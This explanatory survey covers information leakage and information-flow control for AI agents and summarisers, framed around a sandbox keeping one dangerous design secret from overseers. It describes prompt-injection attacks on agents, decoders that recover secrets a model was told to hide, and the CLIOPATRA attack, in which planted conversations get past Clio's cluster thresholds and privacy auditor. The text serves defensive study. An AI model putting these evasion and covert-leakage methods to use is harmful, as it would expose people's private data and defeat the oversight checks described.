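Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may log up to four digits of a customer's credit card number with each purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits, four purchases are enough to reveal a 16-digit number. Each log entry follows the rule on what the shop may release, but that rule does not cover who picks the digits.

Robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers proposed, addresses this by requiring that an attacker who can interfere with the system learn no more than one who only watches it. A flag on fixed batches meets the requirement if nobody outside can influence the batches. Letting an overseer request a flag for any group of designs violates it, because the overseer can keep halving the list of candidates, while a reader of the fixed flag is left with 64.

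Robustness misses many leaks, because it accepts any that the attacker cannot affect. A program that printed the dangerous design's number would be robust if no outsider could alter it. Mantel and Reinhard observe that most approaches control one of the four dimensions and leave the others largely open. *Localized Delimited Release*, by Askarov and Sabelfeld, combines rules about what is released and where, because laundering exploits whichever dimension is unguarded.

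### Checking the rules themselves

With so many competing definitions, Sabelfeld and Sands suggested four principles as sanity checks:

- **Semantic consistency:** rewriting a part of the program that releases nothing, without changing what it does, should not change whether the program counts as secure.
- **Conservativity:** a program with no approved releases should count as secure exactly when it is noninterfering.
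- **Monotonicity of release:** approving a further release should never make a secure program count as insecure.
- **Non-occlusion:** an approved release should not hide another leak.

The last is the easiest to break by accident. Consider a rule that accepts a program if it is noninterfering or if it carries out an approved release at some point. This "naive release" rule satisfies the other three principles, but it accepts the following program:

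```
release (dangerous design is among the first 384)
print number of dangerous design
```

The first line is the approved flag. The second reveals the entire secret, and the rule doesn't catch it because an approved release has already happened. A project would make the same mistake if it stopped reviewing a report once someone had approved the flag.

Delimited release rejects this program because designs 7 and 8 produce the same flag but different printed numbers, but it misses a subtler leak. Sabelfeld and Sands give a program that publishes the square of a secret number in a branch that always runs, while the only approval for publishing the square is in a branch that never runs. Delimited release accepts this program because it collects approvals from the whole program text, including code that never runs. Sabelfeld and Sands don't insist that every definition satisfy all four principles,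 but they treat each failure as a sign of a possible vulnerability.

### Short answers from an isolated model

These rules are easier to apply to ordinary code, which someone can analyse, than to an AI agent, which decides its next step from the text it has read. An attacker can plant instructions in that text, which is known as prompt injection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that enforces release rules outside the model. Each piece of data carries one label for who may read it and another for whether its source is trusted. Anything derived from several pieces inherits the most restrictive labels among them. Before the agent sends a message or takes any other consequential action, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy.

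FIDES can also hide data from the agent's main model. For example, it can store an untrusted email as a variable and show the main model only the variable's name. To get information about the email's contents, the main model queries an isolated model that has no tools. FIDES ranks answer formats by how much information they can carry. A yes/no answer carries the least, a choice from a fixed list carries more, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy can allow a yes/no answer where it would block free text.

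Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The isolated model reads the emails and answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, it puts the details in a second variable, which the main model passes to the calendar without reading. A malicious email might cause a wrong answer, but the main model never reads any instructions the email contains.

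A sandbox could use the same arrangement to keep secrets in. The isolated model would read the results, and only its short answers would reach the overseers. But the name of an answer's format is not enough to judge the risk. A choice from a fixed list of 1,024 designs can reveal the whole secret, and so can ten yes/no answers. When FIDES combines the labels of two yes/no answers, the result is still "yes/no", so the labels do not show how many answers have accumulated. Costa and colleagues say the software could keep a history and check policies against it, and a project with a short secret would need to do that.

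They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. They paired each task with every attack goal in its setting. The table shows results for GPT-4o. Completion rates were measured without attacks, and the attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

| System | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
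|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic agent, policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Without policy checks, FIDES allowed 21 attacks, so hiding data in variables stopped many attacks but not all. The checks stopped every attack on both FIDES and the basic agent, but in most settings they reduced the number of tasks the basic agent completed by much more. Under the same checks, FIDES completed on average 16% more tasks than the basic agent with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and 8% more with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably complete more tasks.

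The zeros depend on how Costa and colleagues labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and a real defender would have no list of those fields. They also left the restricted answer formats out of the benchmark because most tasks did not need them, so the results do not test the ordering of formats from yes/no to free text.

FIDES's guarantee covers data that the agent passes along directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If a sandboxed agent always ordered an extra laboratory test after finding the dangerous design, the order would reveal the week of the discovery even if the form was blank. Preventing such inferences would require forbidding almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

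### Labels that follow files

FIDES can allow an action only if its effects are known in advance. That is feasible for "send email" but not for a command line, where one short command can start other programs, open hundreds of files and contact several servers. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this problem with a system, Flowsh, that watches which files and servers a command actually uses and combines their labels as it runs. Flowsh holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command has finished and passed the policy check, and it blocks forbidden network requests before they leave. The labels stay with the files, so a secret that an agent saves in one session is still treated as secret when another session opens it. A person can approve exceptions.

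Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that required approval for any action it could not guarantee was safe. They ran 17 office tasks and 89 command-line tasks three times each with the GPT-6.2 Sol model.

| | Permissive sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approval requests per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Command-line tasks completed | 77.5% | 67.8% |
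| Approval requests per completed command-line task | 9.7 | 0.4 |

Asking for approval less often matters because people stop reading the requests. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of permission prompts. Their own experiment used a simulated approver that never made a mistake, and they have not tested whether real people make better decisions with the information Flowsh provides.

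They also ran the tasks with nobody to approve anything, and assumed that an attacker gained full control of the model's output as soon as the model read the attacker's text. All 51 attacks succeeded in the permissive sandbox, and none of 40 succeeded against Flowsh. But without approvals, Flowsh completed only 58.8% of the office tasks. It finished all 18 runs that used only trusted data and 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted with confidential data. This is partly because its labels are conservative. Flowsh counts a file as an input if a command opens it, even if the command never reads it.

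Its standard policy is a form of robust declassification. An agent that has read only trusted data may send secrets to anyone, on the assumption that no attacker has steered it. This protects reasonably well against planted instructions but not against a model that signals on purpose, which needs no attacker to steer it. Kim and colleagues note that an operator can remove the exception, but the agent then requests approval more often and completes fewer tasks. A sandbox owner who doesn't trust the model would have to accept these drawbacks.

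### Sending no more than the task needs

Labels determine who may receive a piece of information, but an authorised recipient may still get more than they need. An assistant might know that someone is in hospital on Tuesday, while the person arranging a meeting only needs to know that Wednesday is free. Xu, Fan and colleagues (*MNC*, August 2026) proposed "minimum-necessary communication" for such cases. An application's developers list the possible messages, from a full explanation to a single time slot, and the software sends the least risky one that is enough for the task.

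The message also carries a contract that names the purpose, the recipient and the permitted fields, sets an expiry time, and states whether anyone may forward, log or store the message. In Sabelfeld and Sands's terms, the contract covers what, who, where and when.

Xu and colleagues tested each policy on 600 simulated runs with three small open models. When agents shared information freely, an attacker who read their internal messages could guess the secret 32.6 percentage points more accurately than one who saw only the final result. With minimum-necessary messages, this advantage fell to 3.5 points and task success rose from 37.3% to 56.7%. Short standard messages without a contract protected the secret just as well against this attacker. The contract helped after delivery, by blocking forbidden later uses such as forwarding a message or retrieving it after it had expired. Attempts at such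 uses succeeded 99.9% of the time when the system only rewrote messages, and 0.4% of the time when it enforced contracts.

That enforcement covers only what the software controls. A contract can stop an agent from retrieving an expired message, but an overseer who has read the weekly paragraph can still repeat it to others.

Another version keeps a running total of the estimated risk from past messages and blocks any new message that would push the total over a budget. This table again gives the attacker's advantage in percentage points.

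| Risk budget | Tasks completed | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 |

Raising the budget from 1.0 to 2.0 leaked more with no benefit. These budgets are less reliable than a count of bits or a total ε because they are sums of risk estimates that Xu and colleagues calibrated on sample cases. A new kind of attacker could learn more than the estimated total.

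The method also works less well when the recipient needs evidence that comes from the secret itself, as overseers often do. In a test of 400 such cases, it cut the share of cases that exposed forbidden information from 58.4% to 4.2%, but task success fell from 86.5% to 68.4%. Adding the running total and a trusted intermediary, which did the private part of the work in about 42% of cases, raised success to 80.4% and cut exposure to 1.6%. A sandbox could also use an intermediary, though someone would have to trust it with the secret.

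### A checker that answers "safe" or "blocked"

Lists of approved messages do not help when an agent writes freely. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) addresses this problem. It first shows that an agent cannot be relied on to guard its own secrets. Even with detailed instructions about consent, agents revealed between 44% and 76% of the sensitive items when the requests looked like ordinary shared work.

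The Flowseal system intercepts every attempt by the agent to write or share something. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, Flowseal sends the proposed message to a separate language model, along with the protected records the agent may have drawn on. This model is not given the conversation, so an attacker cannot use the conversation to influence its decision. It returns only SAFE or BLOCKED, because giving a reason could reveal something about the records.

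In tests by Shim and colleagues, Flowseal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items across eight kinds of attack. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five other defences. But when the owner of the data was willing to consent, the agent delivered the requested information only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences. An overseer entitled to a piece of information might therefore have trouble getting it.

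Shim and colleagues prove that no protected information can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. The proof covers the interceptor and the labels, which are ordinary code, but not how often the checker errs, which affects both leakage and task completion. Replacing the checker with one that always answered SAFE raised leakage in one type of attack from 0.5% to 24.9%. One that always answered BLOCKED kept leakage at 1.3%, but the agent then completed no ordinary tasks. The checker's main weakness is paraphrase, a common problem for models that judge text.

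The checker's verdict is also an output, and like a database's refusals, it can leak information to a recipient who can tell whether a message arrived. Flowseal lets an agent reword a blocked message and try again, so a project that used such a checker on its weekly paragraph would need to limit attempts and count each one against the leakage budget.

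## Redaction and prose written by a model that knows the secret

A project can redact its weekly paragraph instead of blocking it, removing the dangerous details and releasing the rest. The remaining text still has to make sense to the overseers, and the context that helps them follow it can also help a reader work out what was removed.

### What a black bar leaves behind

Suppose the paragraph mentions the dangerous design by number, and someone puts a black bar over the digits. The bar's length still shows how many digits it covers. A one-digit bar leaves nine candidates, and a four-digit bar leaves the 25 from 1,000 to 1,024. Either way, the expert who can test 32 designs will find the dangerous one. A three-digit bar, the most likely case, leaves 900. The project can prevent this leak by giving every design a four-digit number, from 0001 to 1024.

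Names leak more than numbers because most typefaces give letters different widths. *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022) measured the effect in PDF files, where most redaction tools replace the text with a box of the same width. A US surname holds about 13.1 bits of uncertainty, taking into account how common each name is. In Courier, which gives every letter the same width, the box reveals only the number of letters, or 2.7 bits. In Times New Roman it reveals 7.8 bits, and a reader who picks the most common name that fits is right 28% of the time.

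Microsoft Word makes the leak worse because, when it saves a PDF, it shifts letters slightly to correct errors that build up along the line. The positions of the letters after a name therefore depend on the letters in the name, and many redaction tools preserve those positions. For files from older versions of Word, the reader's best guess is right 59% of the time in Times New Roman and 81% in Calibri, which was Word's default typeface for years. Turning the page into an image blurs the letter positions but still shows the approximate width of the name. Replacing every removed item with the same short marker and then laying out the page again would remove both clues.

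The rest of the document can also reveal a redacted name. In 2020, Slate magazine worked out many of the redacted names in a deposition by Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Reverse-Engineering the Redactions in the Ghislaine Maxwell Deposition* (2020) pointed to the alphabetical index, which the redactors had left in. A blacked-out entry in such an index must fall alphabetically between its visible neighbours.

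### The Epstein files

Some redactions can be undone without any inference, because the black boxes cover the words without deleting them. In December 2025, while the US Justice Department was releasing its files on Epstein under a new federal law, readers found that they could copy the blacked-out text from certain documents and paste it into a word processor. Washington Examiner reporters recovered some of the text this way (*DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files*). Bland and colleagues had already found more than 6,000 redactions of this kind in public documents, and two of the 11 popular tools they tested left the text in the file.

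The failure affected only part of the release. The PDF Association (2025), an industry body, examined the PDFs in the first seven batches and concluded that the department had redacted them correctly.

Inconsistently redacted copies caused further leaks. *Government says its fixing redactions in Epstein related files* (Associated Press, in The Standard) describes names that the department removed from one copy of a file but left visible in another. DW found two versions of a recorded call to a tip line, one with the caller's phone number bleeped out and the other with the caller's full name and contact details included.

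Todd Blanche of the Justice Department put the redaction errors at about 0.001% of the material. That rate is low for an archive, but a single slip can expose a victim. A single slip can also reveal a short secret in a sandbox, and sending differently redacted copies to different overseers makes a slip more likely, since anyone who pools the copies can see whatever is visible in any of them.

### Naming people in masked interviews

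Even a perfect redaction leaves the surrounding facts. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often AI models can identify people from such facts. They started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about their work. A model turned facts from those pages into an artificial interview with each person about using AI at work. Reviewers then removed people's names and other direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones.

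Wen and Li asked models to name each speaker. The models could run up to ten web searches, with any results from the forum hidden. The five best setups named 47–48% of the speakers. Without web search, three models named 15–28% using only what they had learned in training.

The models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. In the six strongest setups, only 18–45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89–97% of those marked high-confidence. An attacker can therefore discard the rest.

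Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 interviews whose speakers at least one model had already identified. The table shows average accuracy across 12 setups.

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Speakers named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and similar terms | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
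| Replace identifying facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Masking, the standard redaction method, removes words that look like identifiers. After masking, at least one model could still name 85.3% of the speakers. A job description combined with a project and a date can identify someone even when none of those words remain. An anonymised incident report has the same weakness if few organisations could have had that incident.

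False details worked better, but some reasoning models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a smaller test in which an AI attacker recovered 1.53% of the hidden values from visible blanks and none from realistic substitutes. The test used only 100 queries, so the difference is weak evidence. False details in a report to overseers would also cause the same problems as databases that return false answers.

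These figures overstate the risk to an average person, because everyone in the test had a public profile. Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published in anonymised form and found 43 probable matches (3.4%), which they could not confirm.

### Secret words in stories

Dent (2026) reports that the US government plans to use AI to help redact documents that members of the public request. A model that redacts or summarises a document has to read the parts it is supposed to withhold. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether such knowledge shows in what a model writes.

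In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave each model a secret word and told it not to mention or hint at it. The 15 words included "lighthouse", "patience" and "invoice". The model then wrote a story of about 450 words on any subject. None of the stories contained the secret word.

A second copy of the model then took a two-choice test, where chance is 50%. It saw two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one whose secret was a given word. Holtzman and West showed every pair in both orders, because some models tend to choose the first story. In a separate test, the reader had 20 attempts to name the secret word without a list of options.

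| Model | Two-choice score, told not to reveal | Two-choice score, told to actively hide | Words named in 20 attempts, told not to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
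| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

Some of the leaks were blatant. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Other models could detect the signal too, so it is in the text itself. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek did.

To hide the word, models were instructed to avoid any theme or image associated with it. Every model except DeepSeek then scored well below chance, because the stories resembled the secret less than an unrelated story did. Opus, hiding "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over 90. A reader who knows this can reverse the answer, and for GPT-5.4 the reversed answer is right 91.2% of the time.

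Choosing between two stories takes one bit of information. An answer that is right 79.3% of the time supplies about 0.26 bits, and one that is right 91.2% of the time supplies 0.57. By this measure, the stronger instruction raised GPT-5.4's leak from about 0.02 bits to 0.57.

The stronger instruction did help against readers without a list of candidates, who named the exact word in 2 of 210 trials, down from 45. But the reader in the running example has a list of 1,024 designs, so the two-choice test is more relevant.

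Avoidance can also show up across several outputs. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet wrote about lighthouses for at least ten of the 15 secrets, but not when the secret was "lighthouse". Someone who saw all the outputs could find that secret by elimination.

Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) showed no detectable leak, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. In Google's Gemma family, the score rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. A project that switches to a more capable summariser may therefore get better reports that also leak more.

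Short jokes of about 12 words leaked nothing measurable, with scores of 46–55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, so its choice of joke revealed little about which word it held. The choice may have revealed whether Opus had a secret at all, since without one it told a joke about a library all 15 times, but the wording of the two prompts might also explain the difference. Jokes with a long set-up gave the models more to decide, and Sonnet and DeepSeek leaked in those, with scores of 70–72%.

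Holtzman and West also told the model to focus on a different word as a decoy. With Llama 4, the score for the real secret fell to 51%, and the decoy leaked at 71%. The decoy had no such effect on Sonnet.

### Numbers recovered from harmless answers

The reader in those tests had no training for the task, but *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) studies a reader who practises first. The paper describes the attack as a game in which a challenger places a secret in a model's instructions, and the reader sends harmless requests, studies the replies and guesses the secret. Before the game, the reader runs the same public model with made-up secrets and trains a small language model, called a decoder, to recognise how each secret affects the replies. The reader has to know which model the challenger is using and how long the secret is.

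The secrets were random numbers of up to eight digits. All eight models in the study refused every direct request for them. But when the reader asked for something like a list of 20 random two-digit numbers, the decoder recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also recovered 82% of the four-digit secrets from Opus, compared with the 0.01% expected from blind guessing.

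The 82% required a reader who could adapt each request to the digits already recovered, which an overseer who only receives a weekly report cannot do. With fixed requests, the figure was 44%. The two-digit result is also less impressive than it sounds, because there are only 100 two-digit numbers and the decoder had seen every test secret during training. It had seen almost none of the four-digit test secrets.

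GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked less: the decoder recovered some information about one- and two-digit secrets but did no better than chance on secrets of four digits or more.

Avoidance seems to be the cause here too. A model protecting the number 47 tends to leave it out of its lists, and a number missing from many lists stands out. Models that avoided the secret more also leaked more, although this pattern mostly reflects the gap between the resistant models and the rest. When Fairoze and colleagues put several numbers in the instructions, only the protected one leaked. On Opus, the decoder did no better than chance when the instructions made a one-line request for privacy, but it recovered 64% of the digits when they included a long, emphatic confidentiality policy.

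Another of their experiments used ordinary prose. Claude Opus 4.6 received a random selection of one user's stored memories, such as health conditions and financial events, and did routine tasks. The reader had to decide whether the model had received a particular memory.

| Reader | Correct detections | False alarms | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on this model's outputs | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 |
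| Judge that only looks for the memory in the text | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 |

The advantage is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. The trained reader raised many false alarms, but when Fairoze and colleagues limited its false-alarm rate to the judge's 2.4%, it still detected 14.0% of the memories, while the judge detected 8.2%. Some of the memories it detected appeared nowhere in the text, even indirectly. An output checker that looks for signs of the secret works much like the judge, so it can approve a paragraph that still reveals something about the secret to a trained reader.

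### From stories to factual summaries

Models leaked less on the tasks that most resemble the factual reports overseers want. When Holtzman and West asked for five-paragraph essays on any topic, only Llama 4 leaked, apparently through its choice of topic. It scored 71%, while the other four models scored 45–53%. Fairoze and colleagues detected no leak of the secret number in recipes, tables of survey results or trivia quizzes, although all of these contain many numbers.

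This is somewhat reassuring, because a factual summary leaves its writer fewer free choices than a story does. But the secret words and numbers were unrelated to what the models were writing about, whereas a model that summarises the screening of 1,024 designs writes about the material that contains the secret. It has to decide which results to mention and whether to call a batch "routine" or "notable", and knowing which design is dangerous could affect both decisions. Neither study trained a reader on such summaries. The memory experiment comes closest, and its trained reader did find traces.

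A project could test its own summariser inside the sandbox. It would prepare many versions of a week's records that differ only in which design is dangerous, have the model summarise each one, and train a reader to guess the dangerous design from the summaries. The test need not be large, since Fairoze and colleagues' two-digit decoders stopped improving after 200–400 example secrets. If the reader succeeds, the summaries leak, but its failure wouldn't rule out a leak, because a better reader might still succeed.

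Rewording the instructions does not reliably prevent leaks. Asking for discretion did help in the story experiment, where four of the models scored 97–100% without any instruction to keep the word secret. But asking more forcefully reversed the leak in that experiment and increased it in the number experiment. The best wording may differ between models, and a project can find it only by testing.

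### Summaries of a model's reasoning

AI companies already release summaries of text they want to withhold. Their reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, but users see only a summary of that work, partly so that competitors cannot train on the full text. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the summaries are about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning.

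Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether a reader can rebuild a model's full reasoning from a summary of it. They trained a model to expand a question, a summary and an answer into full reasoning, using examples from a weaker model. They tested it on DeepSeek-R1, whose real reasoning is public, and the rebuilt versions scored 52.8 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals. A version that never saw the summary scored 49.0.

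By this measure, the summary revealed little. Most of the overlap came from the question, the answer and general knowledge of how such problems are solved. Zhang and colleagues think the summary contributed more than the score indicates, because summaries also made the individual steps more coherent and correct.

Word overlap shows that rebuilt reasoning resembles the original, but the rebuilt version may contain plausible steps that the original model never took. Those steps can still be useful for training. A small model trained on reasoning rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs solved 52.4% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 16.4% after training on the summaries and answers alone. *RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reconstructs closed models' reasoning without access to the hidden text.

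How much this matters depends on what the sandbox is keeping secret. Nobody can work out an arbitrary fact, such as the number of the dangerous design, from general knowledge. But if the secret is a method that a skilled reader could work out from the problem and the result, leaving the steps out of the summary does little to protect it.

### Keeping the secret from the writer

Opus's short jokes were safe because they hardly varied. Brevity alone would not have been enough, because a single word can name a design. A report is safer when it has few possible versions and ordinary software enforces that limit, as with the typed answers FIDES uses.

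Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, analysed such a restriction for an agent that reads incident records and sends each one to one of 16 destinations. Each record also contains a one-bit private detail that doesn't affect the destination. A free-text message could reveal that bit even if every incident went to the right place. With the restriction, software reads the destination from the agent's message and forwards only that, in a fixed form. The receiver makes the same decisions as before. Pandey and colleagues proved that the most anyone can then learn about the private detail, in bits, is twice the rate of routing errors. At their error rate of 1.4%, that is 0.028 bits. The limit depends on the error rate because a correct message is the same whatever the private detail is.

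The weekly flag cannot have such a low limit, since its correct value depends on the secret, but the paragraph can if its writer never learns which design is dangerous. A fixed program would calculate the count, the average and the flag. The summariser would receive only records of how the work went, such as running times, equipment faults and schedule changes. Its wording could not hint at a design it knew nothing about, and its instructions would not need to mention a secret. Google's Urania similarly writes summaries from keywords alone.

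The summary can then reveal no more about the secret than the summariser's inputs do, but those inputs may reveal a lot. Suppose the records show that one design took three times as long to screen as the others. A summariser that doesn't know why this matters may report it as an interesting detail. Masking the design's number would not help much, for the same reason that masking names did little for the people in the interviews. The project could instead fix in advance which fields the summariser receives, and supply them only as totals for each batch. But the overseers would then not learn from the summaries when a single design behaved unexpectedly.

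## Summaries of many AI conversations

A summary of many records seems safer than a summary of one, because each record's details should disappear into the group. Anthropic relies on this in Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a system that shows its staff what people use the Claude chatbot for without showing them the conversations. Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Like a sandbox's overseers, Clio's analysts see only derived outputs and have to judge from those whether something is going wrong.

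### From conversations to clusters

Clio takes a random sample of conversations and processes it in five steps:

1. A small model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places, contact details and other identifying information.
2. A second program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups similar answers into clusters.
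3. Software drops any cluster that has too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads 50 answers from each remaining cluster, along with 50 similar answers from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence summary. It too has instructions to leave out private information.
5. Another model, the auditor, scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5. A 1 means that the summary could identify an individual, and a 3 that it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Clio removes summaries that score below 3.

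Tamkin and colleagues thought a formal guarantee such as differential privacy would be difficult for such varied text, so they used several imperfect layers of protection and tested the results. Google's Urania later provided such a guarantee, with some loss of detail.

### The developers' evidence

The best-known figure for Clio, 94%, measures accuracy, not privacy. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on 20 topics, spread evenly across 15 languages. Clio's clusters ended up under the right topic for 94% of the conversations, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, the figure was 84%. The researchers suspect that Claude's evasiveness about such subjects explains part of the drop. An overseer looking for harmful conversations should therefore expect accuracy somewhat below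 94%.

To test privacy, they ran the auditor on 5,000 real conversations at three stages. Private information appeared in about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the short answers from the first step. None of the final cluster summaries scored 3 or lower.

That result depends on the auditor's accuracy. The auditor was 98% accurate on a test set of 1,237 examples, but Tamkin and colleagues had made the private examples by inserting fictional details, such as names and addresses, into harmless summaries. The evidence therefore shows that obvious identifiers rarely reach the analysts, but not how much a reader who already knows something about one of the users could learn from a summary. There is also no sign that any of those users was trying to defeat the system.

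### What Clio found about misuse

Clio can find patterns that nobody would notice in a single conversation. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts formed an automated network that produced spam, and the company removed them. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter public description of the system, adds that it exposed attempts to resell access to Claude.

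Clio also revealed errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked for a translation, and they wrongly flagged job seekers' résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

However, the staff who found the misuse could see more than summaries. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the privacy audit, and it can link the results to individual accounts. A few authorised employees can then open the conversations behind a suspicious cluster. Clio would be less useful to them with all its protections on. Tamkin and colleagues say that even without those protections, Clio is no use for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

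### Planting conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests Clio against an attacker who adds conversations to the data. It came out in March 2026, and a later version is a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

The attacker wants to know which disease a particular person mentioned to the chatbot. The attacker already knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of possible diseases. The attacker also knows the minimum cluster size, and can query the models Clio uses and open fake accounts.

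Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations. The attacker plants 49 copies of a conversation that resembles the target's likely question, so that the target's conversation will probably join the same cluster. Each copy contains instructions designed to survive the first model's rewording and make the summarising model include any medical history. If the target's conversation joins the cluster, it reaches 50 and Clio releases a summary that may name the disease. Otherwise, the cluster stays at 49 and Clio drops it.

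A tracker combines permitted questions to get a small group past a minimum size, whereas this attack pads the group with fake conversations. The attacker also learns something from the summary's existence, because 49 fakes alone would have been too few for it to appear. A stranger's similar conversation could in principle bring the cluster up to the minimum instead, but this caused no wrong answers in the tests.

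Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Anthropic's system, which they built from the published description. They ran it on 1,000 real conversations from the public WildChat collection. They added 100 artificial medical conversations as targets and attacked one per run. They tested the copy with four families of models. In the table, a "confident answer" means the attacker found a recognisable summary that named a disease. For the last column, a language model guessed the disease from all the summaries.

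| Models in the copy | Planted conversations joined the target's | Confident answers | Confident answers that were right | Best guess right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 89% | 65% | 98.4% | 81% |
| Llama 3 | 52% | 20% | 100% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 | 46% | 19% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude | 43% | 17% | 100% | 39% |

Without Clio's summaries, a guess based on age, gender and the symptom was right 22% of the time.

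The highest figure, 65%, comes from Qwen, but Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude, so the Claude row is closer to the real system. Claude's 17% is more worrying than its 39%, because for the 17% the attacker knows which answers to trust.

The attack gets much weaker as the number of conversations grows, because the target's conversation is more likely to join some other cluster. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of confident answers fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The confident answers among 100,000 conversations were still all correct, while guesses from the symptoms alone would have been correct about half the time. Anthropic's published studies have mostly used 250,000 conversations or more, so the risk to any one user of the real system is probably small. A sandbox with 1,000 runs is at the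 vulnerable end of this range.

In another test, the secret was an API key, a kind of password for software, which users pasted in when they asked Claude to build an app. The attacker recovered the key, a random string of 24 characters, from 56 of 100 conversations. The users in those conversations had asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably helped preserve it through the first step.

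### Why several layers failed together

One well-designed conversation can defeat all four of Clio's layers, so their failures are not independent. If they were independent and each layer failed one time in ten, all four would fail together only once in 10,000 times. Tamkin and colleagues had acknowledged that failures might be correlated across stages but considered privacy violations unlikely.

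One cause is that the models mainly look for identifying details, and a disease without a name attached looks anonymous. When Claude described the target conversations in the first step, its answers still mentioned the disease 49% of the time. Those mentions can help this attacker, who already knows who the person is and is trying to learn the disease.

Anthropic tells users that its thresholds require each insight to represent "a meaningful diversity of users", but a minimum cluster size cannot ensure this, because software that counts accounts cannot distinguish 50 people from one person and an attacker with 49 fake accounts. Keeping the cluster small also helps the attacker, because the summarising model receives a sample of 50 answers, which always includes the target's when the cluster has exactly 50.

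The auditor should have caught the leak in the basic attack, since the summaries openly gave details such as ages, genders and symptoms. Annamalai and colleagues ran the auditor on 163 clusters from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score. Its stated reasons were that they contained no names and the medical details were common. Using a more capable model as the auditor made no difference. Tamkin and colleagues had used the same kind of auditor to conclude that the summaries of 5,000 conversations were safe, so this result also weakens that earlier evidence.

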